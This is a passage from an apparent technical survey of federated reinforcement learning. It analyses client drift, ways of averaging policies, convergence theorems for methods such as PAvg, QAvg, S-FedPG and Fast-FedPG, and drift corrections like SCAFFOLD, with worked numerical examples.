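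The loss caused by drift is also different from the loss caused by sharing one policy. At the true optimum of 0.8, the two clients' mean loss is 0.2, although each could reach 0 alone. No training method can avoid that loss while both clients use the same $\theta$. Drift over ten local steps adds another 0.048. Experiments in reinforcement learning rarely separate the two losses, because the best common policy is usually too hard to compute.

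Hostile updates are a third problem, separate from client drift and sampling noise. A drifting client follows the protocol and reports its result honestly, whereas an attacker can upload anything. *Effective Unbounded Drift Control in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) makes this distinction by separating client drift from disturbances of the aggregation, such as lost messages and free-riders. However, it also counts noisy data as a cause of client drift, which blurs the distinction between drift and sampling noise. A server may struggle to tell honest clients from hostile ones because honest uploads can also differ widely. At the ten-step fixed point, for example, the two honest clients upload 0.21 and 0.998.

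Uneven participation can produce a similar shift even without drift. *FEDERAGE* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) shows that plain averaging then optimises an objective that weights clients by how often they take part. If one client takes part in each round, and client 1 does so three times as often as client 2, the model settles around 0.57 even with a single local step. This is close to where it settles with ten local steps and equal participation.

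### How a drifting policy changes its own data

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a client trains on data sampled from its own policy, so each local step changes both the policy and the data used for the next gradient. *PubSwap* (2026), which studies federated reinforcement learning for language models, accounts for this in its analysis of drift by assuming that the gradient varies smoothly when the parameters and the distribution of sampled responses change together. This is a stronger condition than smoothness on fixed data. It limits the feedback between policy and data but does not show how large that feedback is.

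The feedback works through the states that a policy visits. For a softmax policy, which turns one adjustable number per action into probabilities, the gradient for action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

$$d^\pi(s)\;\pi(a|s)\;\big(Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$. States that a client stops visiting almost disappear from its gradient.

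Suppose two robots, clients 1 and 2, start a round with the same policy, which takes the left door half the time. After some local steps, client 1 takes it 90% of the time and client 2 only 10%. Decisions in the left-hand room had equal weight in both clients' gradients when the round began, but now have nine times as much weight in client 1's as in client 2's. The next average may return both clients to taking the left door half the time. Client 2 would then often enter the left-hand room, where the shared policy was shaped mostly by client 1's environment.

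The same feedback affects action probabilities. With two actions, the gradient on the difference between their softmax parameters is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. This factor rises from 0.09 at $p=0.1$ to 0.25 at $p=0.5$, so a client's gradient grows as it shifts towards the better action, until $p$ reaches one half. Drift in reinforcement learning can therefore speed up before it slows down, whereas in the quadratic example every client's gradient shrinks from the first step. The drift need not keep growing, because the gradient shrinks again as $p$ approaches 1 and each averaging step returns all clients to the same policy.

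### Averaging probabilities, parameters, values or weights

The effect of drift also depends on what the server averages. If two heating controllers turn the heating on with probabilities 0.99 and 0.20 in the same state, averaging the probabilities gives 0.595, while averaging the softmax parameters gives 0.83. The second result is higher because a probability close to 1 requires a large parameter, which dominates the mean.

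When a server averages probabilities, each client can move the result only by a limited amount. With two clients, each contributes half of the average, however certain the other is. Softmax parameters are unbounded, so a client can gain influence by training until it is nearly certain, even if the choice has little effect on its return. Averaged Q-values do reflect how much the choice affects return, but they can combine the dynamics of incompatible environments, as QAvg's do.

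Averaging network weights can also fail because different weights can represent the same policy. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$ returns the input unchanged both when $u=v=1$ and when $u=v=-1$. Averaging these weights gives $u=v=0$, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Clients start each round from the same weights, so such a mismatch is unlikely after a few small steps, but the risk grows with longer local training.

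Network averaging can still work well. Jin and colleagues extended QAvg to deep Q-networks and also averaged the actor and critic networks of another algorithm, DDPG. They trained both algorithms on simulated tasks such as balancing poles of different lengths and running with legs of different lengths. The averaged networks earned higher mean returns across the clients than variants that never communicated during training.

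### PAvg and its guarantee

At each local step of PAvg, a client moves its table of action probabilities along its policy gradient. The result may contain negative numbers or rows that do not sum to 1, so the client projects each row onto the nearest valid set of probabilities. After $H$ steps the server averages the tables.

Jin and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that the best policy found in $T$ updates satisfies

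$$\max_{t<T} J(\bar\pi_t)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-c\,\Big(\kappa_2+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best common policy and $c$ hides constants and logarithms. The heterogeneity measure $\kappa_2$ is the mean distance between a client's policy gradient and the average gradient, for the policy at which that distance is largest. Written out with the number of local steps, the error term has the form

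$$C_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big(C_2H^{-1/2}+C_3H^{1/2}+C_4H^{5/2}\Big).$$

$C_1$ is a floor due to heterogeneity that remains even after unlimited training. The $C_2$ term reflects the distance from the starting policy to a good one, and it falls with $H$ because the theorem's step sizes grow with $H$. The $C_3$ term comes from differences between the clients' gradients, and the $C_4$ term comes from their policies moving apart during local training. Doubling $H$ cuts the $C_2$ term by 29% but multiplies the $C_4$ term by 5.7, so an intermediate $H$ may be best for a fixed training length.

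All three terms in $H$ vanish as $T$ grows, because the step sizes shrink during training. In this bound, the number of local steps affects how fast PAvg improves but not the floor it reaches.

The proof supports a weaker rate than the theorem states. The appendix applies this error term to the square of the gradient's size (adjusted for the projection), but the loss in return is proportional to the size itself. Taking the square root gives an error that falls as $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, and a floor that contains $\sqrt{\kappa_2}$ as well as $\kappa_2$. The floor still goes to zero as the clients become identical.

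### Local steps on the windy cliffs

Jin and colleagues tested different numbers of local steps on five versions of a 4×4 grid. The agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling off a cliff. Wind pushes it down with a probability between 0 and one third, depending on the client. The table shows the mean return across the clients at the end of training, with standard errors for the projected version of PAvg and for a version that averages softmax parameters.

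| Local steps | QAvg | Softmax PAvg | Projected PAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129.55 | 126.92 ± 0.19 | 122.08 ± 0.30 |
| 2 | 129.55 | 129.56 ± 0.17 | 123.28 ± 0.29 |
| 4 | 129.55 | 129.65 ± 0.17 | 124.94 ± 0.27 |
| 8 | 129.55 | 129.62 ± 0.17 | 126.03 ± 0.25 |
| 16 | 129.55 | 129.54 ± 0.17 | 125.64 ± 0.24 |
| No communication | 129.12 | 127.01 ± 0.18 | 90.92 ± 0.41 |

Projected PAvg performs best with 8 local steps and softmax PAvg with 4, although the softmax results for 2 to 16 steps differ by less than one standard error. A clearer pattern is that both versions do worse with a single local step, whereas drift alone would make a single step best. The likely reason is slower optimisation, as in the $C_2$ term, so the table probably reflects both training speed and the bias from drift.

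In the bottom row, clients train alone and the server averages their results once. QAvg then scores 0.43 points below its best result, softmax PAvg 2.64 below its best and projected PAvg 35.11 below its best. The clients' best policies cannot conflict very much, or the average of separately trained Q-tables would have done worse. Projected PAvg may drop the most because averaging conflicting policies produces random actions, which are dangerous beside a cliff.

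Drift does not explain all of projected PAvg's weakness, however. In Jin and colleagues' separate heterogeneity experiment, it scored only 119.97 with five identical clients, while QAvg and softmax PAvg scored 133.97. At the highest level of heterogeneity, its score fell to 103.53, while the other two methods' scores fell by less than half a point.

QAvg converges to the same limit for every finite number of local steps $H$ because its step sizes decay. Jin and colleagues prove that the mean distance between the clients' Q-tables and their average is at most $4\eta_t(H-1)/(1-\gamma)$, which falls to zero with the step size $\eta_t$. With a constant step size, QAvg's limit would generally depend on $H$, as the fixed point does in the quadratic example.

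Taking more local steps $H$ per round again slows convergence per update. QAvg's error bound is proportional to $H/(t+H)$ after $t$ updates. After $R$ rounds, $t=RH$ and this ratio is $1/(R+1)$ for every $H$, so the theorem doesn't show that extra local steps reduce communication. Jin and colleagues' training curves also show slower convergence per update as $H$ grows.

### Drift in image classifiers and world models

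Research on supervised federated learning often measures drift directly. *FedSCAM (Federated Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Clustered Aggregation and Modulation)* (2026) records the mean distance between the clients' weights and the global model in each round, on CIFAR-10 images split unevenly between clients. Clients drifted furthest under FedSAM, which perturbs each client's weights by a fixed amount to find flatter minima. They drifted less under federated averaging and the paper's own method, by similar amounts.

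This distance measures how far clients move but not how much harm the movement does. Two clients with quadratic losses of curvature 1 and optima at 0 and 1 each move 0.33 away from the shared model in ten steps of size 0.1, yet their average stays at the optimum. The distance is even harder to interpret for policies, because a small change in a network's weights can alter one decision and therefore every later state.

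A closer comparison comes from world models, networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Trajectory Heterogeneity in Federated World Model Learning*, trained such models on intensive-care records for eight disease groups. They divided the records among simulated clients by severity of illness, so one patient's history could be split between clients as the illness worsened or improved. Using five severity bands instead of three raised federated averaging's prediction error in 15 of 16 comparisons. FedProx, which penalises distance from the global model, reduced the mean error by only 0.56% and did not consistently improve predictions 32 hours ahead.

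The higher error is consistent with drift, but drift may not be the main cause. Using more bands also increased the number of clients from 30 to 50 and shortened the unbroken stretches of each patient's history. Training lasted only five rounds, with a tenth of the clients in each. On average across diseases, clients trained on only 8 to 21% of the 32-hour windows that pooled records would have provided.

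The algebra of the quadratic example should also apply to reinforcement learning near a well-behaved optimum, where the return is roughly quadratic in the parameters. Away from such an optimum, studies on fixed data probably miss part of the drift, because training does not change the data. For example, training a world model on hospital records does not change which treatments those records contain.

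## What has been proved about convergence

A convergence theorem bounds the distance between what the server holds after a given amount of training and some target, such as the best common policy. In federated reinforcement learning the bounds mostly have this shape:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \text{optimisation error} + \text{sampling noise} + \text{heterogeneity floor}.$$

The optimisation error shrinks with training. The sampling noise also shrinks with the number of clients. $M$ clients collect $M$ times as much data, so each needs only about $1/M$ of the samples it would need alone to reach the same noise level, which is called linear speedup. The heterogeneity floor comes from differences between the clients, so it remains even after unlimited training.

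The error floor depends on the target as well as on the algorithm. Two theorems about the same method can have very different floors because one measures error against the optimum for the averaged environment and the other against each client's own optimum.

### Value estimation and SARSA

The simplest case is estimating the value of a fixed policy. In temporal-difference learning, a client repeatedly moves its estimate of a state's value towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

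Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Client 1 stays in the state forever, so its value there is 10. Client 2's episode ends after one step, so its value is 1. An expected local update changes the shared estimate $V$ by $\eta(1-0.1V)$ in client 1 and by $\eta(1-V)$ in client 2.

With one local step per round, these changes cancel at $V=1.82$, the correct value in the averaged environment, where the episode ends with probability one half at every step. With ten local steps of size 0.1, the estimate settles at 2.15, and with unlimited local steps it settles at 5.5, the mean of the two clients' values. All three estimates are far below client 1's value of 10. More local training therefore increases the error if the target is the averaged environment's value, but reduces it if the target is the clients' mean value.

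SARSA uses the same kind of update to learn Q-values, but the policy that collects the data changes as the Q-values do. *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, proves convergence for a federated version, FedSARSA, which represents Q-values as a weighted sum of fixed features. Clients may differ in both dynamics and rewards. The shared policy becomes near-optimal for every client, with an error proportional to how much the clients differ. The variance from sampling noise falls in inverse proportion to the number of clients, which is a linear speedup.

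*Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic* points out that this analysis targets the averaged environment. This is reasonable when clients are similar, because each client's environment is then close to the average. If clients differ greatly, an error floor proportional to heterogeneity may be larger than any possible return.

Mangold, Berthier and Moulines analyse the same algorithm by writing out exactly how a client's error evolves over several local steps. They prove that the algorithm converges with many local steps and that linear speedup holds up to smaller terms, which arise because successive samples from one client are correlated.

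### Q-learning and exploration

Clients that explore differently can help each other. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, study clients that share one environment but follow different exploration policies. Earlier analyses assumed that Q-tables were averaged with equal weights and required every client to visit every state-action pair. Woo and colleagues give more weight to clients that updated an entry more often, and prove linear speedup as long as the clients together cover every pair.

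For example, suppose client 1 spends 10% of its time on some state-action pair and client 2 never visits it. A bound based on the least-covered pair of any single client is then infinite, while one based on average coverage uses 5%. Heterogeneity does not put a floor on the error because all clients are learning the same Q-table. The result does not apply to clients with different dynamics, since client 1's experience may be wrong for client 2.

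*On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, by Wang, Yang and Su, covers clients with different dynamics. It finds linear speedup in the sampling noise and shows that the error relative to the averaged environment's Q-table can go to zero. However, it also proves that with $H > 1$ local steps, the error cannot fall faster than order $H/T$ after $T$ updates, for a wide range of step sizes.

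Beyond a certain point, extra local steps therefore do not reduce the number of rounds. Jin and colleagues' upper bound for QAvg has the same dependence on $H$, so this dependence is probably real and not a weakness of their proof. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a fixed step size, the error falls quickly at first, then rises and levels off.

These results assume clients already have suitable data. *Federated UCBVI* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) also makes the clients explore. Each client estimates its own transition probabilities from counts, and the server averages the resulting Q-values, weighting each client by how often it visited the state-action pair. The server then adds a bonus for rarely visited pairs. The analysis assumes each client's dynamics mix a common part with a small individual part, so one client's samples are informative about the others.

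The theorem bounds regret, the total return lost during training compared with the best common policy. With $M$ clients, the bound on average regret per client after $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{T/M}$, plus a term proportional to heterogeneity. The first term is $1/\sqrt{TM}$ per episode, so with ten times as many clients, each client needs a tenth as many episodes to reduce that term to the same value.

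### The descent lemma for policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods need a different kind of proof, because the return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters. Labbi and colleagues give the most complete one for clients that differ. Their first step is a descent lemma, which bounds how much one round of federated averaging improves the average objective $J$. The expected improvement is at least

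$$\frac{\eta H}{4}\|\nabla J\|^2-\underbrace{8\eta^3L_2^2H^2(H-1)\zeta^2}_{\text{drift}}-\underbrace{\frac{3\eta^2L_2H\sigma^2}{2M}}_{\text{noise}}-2\eta H\beta^2-\text{higher-order noise}.$$

Here $\nabla J$ is the gradient at the start of the round, and $\zeta$ is the largest possible distance between one client's gradient and the average gradient. $L_2$ limits how quickly gradients change as the parameters move, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a client's gradient estimate. $\beta$ is the bias from cutting trajectories off after a finite number of steps.

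The drift term follows from a short chain of reasoning:

1. After $h$ local steps, client $c$ has moved a distance of roughly $\eta h\|\nabla J_c\|$.
2. Its gradient has therefore changed by at most about $L_2\eta h\|\nabla J_c\|$. If no gradient changed, $H$ local steps would have the same effect as one step $H$ times as long.
3. The mean of $\|\nabla J_c\|^2$ over clients is at most $\|\nabla J\|^2+\zeta^2$.
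4. The part that contains $\|\nabla J\|^2$ cancels some of the improvement, which is why the first term has a factor of one quarter instead of one half. The part that contains $\zeta^2$ is the drift term.

The drift term is zero when $H=1$. When $H>1$, it can cancel the improvement only if $\|\nabla J\|$ is below about $5.7\,\eta L_2H\zeta$. This threshold is roughly proportional to the step size and the number of local steps, like the bias in the previous section's quadratic example.

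In this bound, the main noise term falls as $1/M$, but client drift does not depend on $M$, and the higher-order noise term does not fall with $M$. The higher-order term arises because noise moves each client during its local steps, and the objective's curvature turns some of that movement into bias.

### Why a small gradient may not mean a good policy

The descent lemma shows that training drives the gradient close to zero. Many analyses prove nothing stronger, so they guarantee only an approximate stationary point.

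Tyurin, Spiridonov and Rudenko (2025), in *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, give such a guarantee for clients with arbitrary differences in dynamics and rewards. Their method, Malenia NIGT, updates only after it has gradients from all clients at the same parameters, so the clients do not drift. Heterogeneity creates no error floor, because the average objective has a stationary point however much the clients differ. *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic* also proves convergence towards a stationary point, but with an error floor proportional to heterogeneity, because its clients share one critic and a single value estimate cannot be right for all of them.

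For a single client, a small gradient does imply a good policy under certain conditions. If the policy is not optimal, some state has an action with a positive advantage. By the softmax gradient formula in the previous section, the gradient there is non-zero as long as the policy visits the state and still tries the action. The Łojasiewicz inequality makes this precise:

$$\|\nabla J_c(\theta)\|^2\ge 2\mu_c(\theta)\,\big(J_c^*-J_c(\theta)\big)^2,$$

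where $J_c^*$ is client $c$'s own best return. The factor $\mu_c(\theta)$ contains the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to one of the client's best actions. A policy that has almost ruled out a good action can therefore have a tiny gradient and still be far from optimal.

The average objective need not satisfy such an inequality, because clients' gradients can cancel while each is still large. Labbi and colleagues give an example with two clients, where $x$ is the probability of choosing one of two actions in the first state. That action takes client 1 to a reward with certainty and client 2 to a reward with probability 0.01. The other action leaves client 1 in the first state and takes client 2 to a reward with probability 0.99. Both clients also receive a bonus for acting randomly.

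The paper shows the problem with a plot. Its formula gives an average objective with a peak of about 4.87 near $x=0.008$, a dip of about 3.77 near $x=0.5$, and a second peak of about 4.13 near $x=0.955$. Exact gradient ascent that starts to the right of the dip stops at the lower peak. The example is rather extreme, with a discount of 0.999 and a randomness bonus that accounts for most of the objective, but it is enough to rule out a general inequality. It also shows that a method guaranteed to reach a stationary point can still end at the lower peak.

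### Using the clients' own inequalities

Labbi and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the inequality to each client before averaging. Let $\mu$ be the smallest of the clients' factors. Since client $c$'s gradient is within $\zeta$ of the average gradient,

$$\sqrt{2\mu}\,\big(J_c^*-J_c(\theta)\big)\;\le\;\|\nabla J_c(\theta)\|\;\le\;\|\nabla J(\theta)\|+\zeta.$$

Averaging over clients and squaring gives

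$$\mu\,\big(J^*-J(\theta)\big)^2\;\le\;\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2+\zeta^2,\qquad J^*=\frac1M\sum_c J_c^*.$$

A small average gradient now implies a small gap, up to an error of about $\zeta/\sqrt\mu$. Substituting this into the descent lemma shows that each round reduces a gap $\delta$ by at least $\tfrac14\eta H\mu\delta^2$, minus the error terms. Halving the gap quarters the guaranteed progress per round, so S-FedPG, the unregularised method, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ rounds to reach a gap of $\epsilon$.

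The regularised method, RS-FedPG, adds $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step, where the temperature $\lambda$ sets how much randomness is rewarded. Each client then satisfies a stronger inequality, with $J_c^*-J_c$ in place of its square. Progress per round is now proportional to the gap, so the gap shrinks by a constant factor each round, and reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ rounds.

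| | S-FedPG | RS-FedPG |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | $1/\epsilon$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Trajectories per client | $1/(M\epsilon^3)$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)/(M\epsilon)$ |
| Floor from dynamics | $\varepsilon_P/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt{\mu}\big)$ | $\varepsilon_P^2/\big((1-\gamma)^6\tilde\mu\big)$ |
| Floor from rewards | $\varepsilon_r/\big((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{\mu}\big)$ | $\varepsilon_r^2/\big((1-\gamma)^4\tilde\mu\big)$ |

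The table omits constants and factors in $\lambda$. $\tilde\mu$ is the regularised counterpart of $\mu$. The rates hold only for an $\epsilon$ above the floor. Both theorems also require that episodes can start in any state.

Linear speedup also holds only up to a certain number of clients $M$. Beyond that, noise is no longer the bottleneck, and each client still has to take enough steps to reach a good policy. For S-FedPG, this limit on $M$ rises as the target accuracy becomes stricter, because noise then matters more.

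The faster rate applies to the regularised objective. The entropy bonus can add up to $\lambda\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ to the return over an episode, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, a temperature of 0.05 and a discount of 0.95, this is about 1.4, compared with a maximum return of 20 when rewards are at most 1. The best regularised policy could fall short of the best value of the true objective by up to that much, in addition to the floor.

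### An assumption that conflicting clients can break

The theorem for S-FedPG assumes that $\mu$ stays above some positive number throughout training. Labbi and colleagues call this restrictive, and note that analyses of single agents need similar conditions. For a single agent, the assumption can hold when training succeeds, since a policy that converges to the best action gives that action a probability close to 1.

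In a federation, $\mu$ depends on the best actions of every client. Suppose 99 clients need one action in some state and the last client needs another. If the best common policy always follows the majority, successful training drives both the probability of the last client's action and $\mu$ to zero, so the assumption fails. The assumption is more plausible when clients agree on the best actions, or when the best common policy has to stay random.

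RS-FedPG does not need this assumption. After averaging, the server raises any action probability below a tiny threshold to a minimum value and subtracts the difference from that of the most likely action. The entropy bonus is steep near zero probability, so with a small enough threshold this correction never lowers the regularised objective. Labbi and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 5.2, which gives an explicit minimum probability.

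### What the floor measures

The gap in both theorems is the distance from $J^*$, the mean of the clients' own optima. A common policy may be unable to reach this benchmark. In the waiting-state example, each client could earn 90 alone, while the best common policy without memory earns 81.8. Even an algorithm that always found this policy would have a gap of 8.2, so any valid floor for such policies must be at least 8.2.

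The floor therefore includes error from the compromise between clients, and the proof shows that little of the floor comes from drift. In each round, the clients' inequalities contribute $\tfrac14\eta H\zeta^2$ to the error, while drift contributes at most $8\eta^3L_2^2H^2(H-1)\zeta^2$, which is $32\eta^2L_2^2H(H-1)$ times as much. S-FedPG's theorem requires $\eta HL_2\le 1/74$, so by this reference's own calculation that ratio is at most 0.006.

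A smaller step size reduces the drift further but does not change the rest of the floor. The rest also remains with a single local step, when S-FedPG is just stochastic gradient ascent on the average objective.

Clients that differ only in their rewards are a clearer example. Labbi and colleagues prove that the average objective of such clients is that of one ordinary Markov decision process with the mean reward. The optimum of this process is the best common policy, and single-agent policy gradients can find it. The floor is still positive because the clients would learn different policies if they trained alone.

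Labbi and colleagues suggest adapting SCAFFOLD's drift correction to reduce the heterogeneity bias. This may well improve training, but it would leave the floor they proved almost unchanged. Showing the benefit would require a theorem that measures progress towards the best common policy. Fed-UCBVI's regret is already measured against that policy, though Fed-UCBVI is a different kind of algorithm.

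The main guarantees therefore have quite different targets:

| Method | How clients differ | Target | Heterogeneity floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSARSA | Dynamics and rewards | Near-optimal policy for every client | Proportional to heterogeneity |
| Q-learning (Woo and colleagues) | Exploration only | Optimal Q-table of the shared environment | None |
| Q-learning (Wang and colleagues) | Dynamics | Q-table of the averaged environment | None |
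| Federated actor-critic | Dynamics and rewards | Stationary point of the average objective | Proportional to heterogeneity |
| Malenia NIGT | Dynamics and rewards | Stationary point of the average objective | None |
| S-FedPG and RS-FedPG | Dynamics and rewards | Mean of the clients' own optima | Includes the cost of compromise |
| Fed-UCBVI | Dynamics and rewards | Best common policy | Term proportional to heterogeneity |

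All of these methods have some form of linear speedup in the noise. A method with no floor in this table is not necessarily better for the clients. Federated Q-learning can converge exactly to the averaged environment's optimum and still earn no reward in any real client's environment, as the counterexample to Jin and colleagues' Lemma 1 shows.

### How large the constants are

Whether these theorems are useful in practice depends on their constants. For S-FedPG, the part of the floor due to dynamics is $13\,\varepsilon_P/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt\mu\big)$ in the paper's simplified bound. At a discount of 0.95 this is $104{,}000\,\varepsilon_P/\sqrt\mu$. With eight states, $\sqrt\mu$ cannot exceed one quarter, so this part of the floor is below the maximum return of 20 only if $\varepsilon_P$ is less than about 0.00005, which would require almost identical clients.

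The regularised bound is far weaker. Lemma 5.2 guarantees a minimum action probability of

$$\tau_\lambda=\min\left(\frac13\exp\left(-\frac{16+8\gamma\lambda\log|A|}{\lambda(1-\gamma)^2\rho_{\min}}\right),\;\frac{1}{3^8|A|^4}\right),$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of starting in any state. The paper's gridworld has eight states, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and a uniform starting distribution, and its speedup experiments use a temperature of 0.05. With these values, the numerator in the exponent is 16.53 and the denominator is 0.0000156. The minimum probability is therefore about $e^{-1{,}058{,}000}$, or $10^{-459{,}000}$. This is this reference's own calculation from the published formula.

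The number of rounds in the theorem is proportional to $1/\tau_\lambda^2$, which is more than $10^{900{,}000}$. The heterogeneity floor contains the same factor, so it exceeds any possible return unless the clients are practically identical. Raising the temperature $\lambda$ would not make the bound useful, because even as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the exponent rises only to about −33,700, and by then the entropy bonus would far outweigh the reward.

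The correction step would also have no practical effect at these settings. Double-precision numbers cannot represent positive values below about $10^{-324}$, so a computer would round the threshold to zero. RS-FedPG's good experimental results must come from the entropy bonus and averaging, not from the step the proof relies on.

The theorem still proves that the method converges at a certain rate in $\epsilon$ and that the floor disappears when clients become identical. But a designer cannot use it to determine how many rounds to run or how much heterogeneity is acceptable.

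### Speedup in experiments

Labbi and colleagues tested whether more clients speed up training in practice. They ran both methods with 2, 10 and 50 clients in the synthetic environment and the gridworld they had used for the comparison with Q-learning, but without the two added reward states. The synthetic environment has five states and four actions. In the gridworld, moves succeed 80% of the time under the shared dynamics.

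Each client's transition probabilities were a blend of shared and individual ones, with an individual share of 0 or 0.3. In both environments and at both shares, larger federations converged in fewer iterations per client. The result at 0.3 is much better than the theorem guarantees, since that share is far beyond the range where the theorem's floor is informative.

The results support a speedup but are weaker evidence that it is linear. The paper plots returns over training, averaged over four runs, and does not report how many samples each federation needed to reach a fixed return. With a linear speedup, each client in a federation of 50 would need one twenty-fifth as many samples as each client in a federation of 2. The comparison is also harder to interpret when clients differ, because the two federations then have different average objectives, so the best achievable return can change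 as well as the speed.

### Misspecified models and misspecified rewards

Some convergence theorems cover "misspecified" problems, but the word has a different meaning there than in research on reward gaming. In *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026) assume that a known set of $d$ features describes each state and action. In their ideal case, rewards and transition probabilities are exactly linear in these features and all clients share the same environment. In the misspecified case, each client's rewards and transition probabilities may differ from a common linear model by up to $\xi$.

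Fed-LSVI fits the linear model without collecting trajectories on the server. Clients upload summary statistics for the last step of an episode, receive the updated model for that step, and use it to compute the statistics for the previous step. In the ideal case, with $M$ clients and a fixed number of episodes, the regret per client falls as $1/\sqrt M$.

Misspecification adds a term of order $\xi MdH^2T$ to the total regret, where $H$ is here the length of an episode and $T$ the number of episodes per client. Dividing by the $MT$ episodes gives a floor of order $\xi dH^2$ per episode. An episode's return is at most $H$, so the bound is informative only if $\xi$ is well below $1/(dH)$. With $d = 10$ features and $H = 20$ steps, $\xi$ must be well below 0.005, even before constants and logarithms are included. Liang and colleagues also measure regret against each client's own optimum, so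 their floor includes the loss from compromising between clients, as the floor for S-FedPG does.

A small $\xi$ means that the model fits the reward clients receive, but not that this reward expresses what the designer wants. For the heating controller whose motion sensor misses sleeping people, the proxy reward is exactly linear in the features if they include energy use and the discomfort the sensor detects. With suitable dynamics, $\xi$ could then be zero, and the theorem would guarantee that the controllers learn to turn the heating off at night.

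Conversely, a correct reward can count as misspecified under Liang and colleagues' theorem. This would happen if the reward penalised the square of the temperature shortfall but the features included only the shortfall. The other convergence theorems in this section also don't establish whether the reward is right, since each measures return, regret or value with whatever reward the clients train on.

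## Methods that reduce drift or relax the single average

Local training can keep federated averaging from reaching the best common policy, and even that policy may work badly for some clients. Drift corrections change how clients train between averaging rounds to bring the result closer to the best common policy. Other methods let each client keep its own policy or replace the average objective with a different one. Results for the two groups are not directly comparable, because separate policies can achieve a higher return than the best common policy, which is the upper limit for drift corrections.

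### One round with control variates

SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of drift, gives each client a control variate $v_c$. This is a running estimate of the client's gradient at the shared model. The server keeps the mean of these estimates, $\bar v$, and each local step becomes

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c-\eta\,\big(g_c(\theta_c)-v_c+\bar v\big),$$

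where $g_c$ is the gradient of the client's loss. At the start of a round, $g_c(\theta_c)$ and $v_c$ are roughly equal, so every client moves along the mean gradient. In later steps, $g_c(\theta_c)-v_c$ measures how much the client's own gradient has changed since the round began, and the client uses this as a guess at how much the mean gradient has changed.

The two quadratic clients from the section on drift show the effect. Their curvatures are 1 and 4, their own optima are 0 and 1, and the common optimum is 0.8. With ten local steps of size 0.1, plain averaging settles at 0.604. Suppose the server starts a corrected round from that point, with exact control variates.

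| | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient at 0.604 | 0.604 | −1.583 |
| Mean gradient | −0.490 | −0.490 |
| Correction added to every step | −1.094 | 1.094 |
| Model after one corrected step | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Model after ten corrected steps | 0.923 | 0.726 |
| Model after ten uncorrected steps | 0.211 | 0.998 |

The corrected models average 0.824 after the first round and 0.797 after the second. The error relative to the common optimum of 0.8 changes sign and shrinks by a factor of eight each round. Closing 99% of the gap takes three rounds, compared with 17 when clients take one local step per round. Once the server is at 0.8, the mean gradient is zero and neither client moves.

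The correction can also overshoot, because it uses the change in each client's own gradient to estimate the change in the mean gradient. If the curvatures were 1 and 9 and local training were unlimited, the error would grow by 78% every round. Applying only half of the averaged change would instead shrink the error to 39% of its previous size each round.

### Drift correction for policy gradients

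Fast-FedPG applies the same idea to policies. Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2024), in *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, write the local step as

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c-\eta\,\big(\hat g_c(\theta_c)-\hat g_c(\bar\theta)+\hat g(\bar\theta)\big),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the shared policy at the start of the round, the hats mark estimates from sampled trajectories, and $\hat g$ is the mean over clients. They turn rewards into costs, which is why the update descends. The server then moves the shared policy by the average change times a global step size of at most 1, which can limit overshooting.

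The control variates here are fresh gradient estimates at the current shared policy. They require a second exchange in each round, in which every client estimates its gradient at the newly broadcast average and uploads it, and the server sends back the mean. Errors in these estimates have little direct effect on the server's average because the corrections always sum to zero across clients.

Zhu and colleagues' main theorem covers clients with the same dynamics but different rewards, so their average objective equals the objective of a single environment with the mean reward. They assume gradient domination, meaning that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. With exact gradients, the gap to the best common policy then shrinks by a constant factor each round. With sampled trajectories, it falls as $1/(MHT)$ after $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, which is a linear speedup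 with no error floor from heterogeneity.

Unlike the bounds for S-FedPG and RS-FedPG, this guarantee measures progress against the best common policy. But it relies on gradient domination, a strong assumption for policies that may give good actions near-zero probability. Without that assumption, Fast-FedPG is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{MHT}$, though this weaker guarantee holds even when the clients' dynamics differ.

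### Value estimation without drift

For value estimation, removing drift can move the estimate further from what clients need. *SCAFFLSA* (Mangold, Samsonov and colleagues, 2024) adds control variates to federated linear stochastic approximation, which includes temporal-difference learning with linear features. The number of communication rounds then grows logarithmically rather than polynomially with the required accuracy.

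SCAFFLSA's target is the solution of the clients' averaged equations. In the earlier one-state example, plain averaging settles at 2.15 with ten local steps. With control variates, it would settle at 1.82 for any number of local steps. That is the exact value in the averaged environment, but it is further from the clients' mean value of 5.5 than the 2.15 from plain averaging. SCAFFLSA therefore corrects the drift but still gives the value of a fictitious, averaged environment.

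### Momentum

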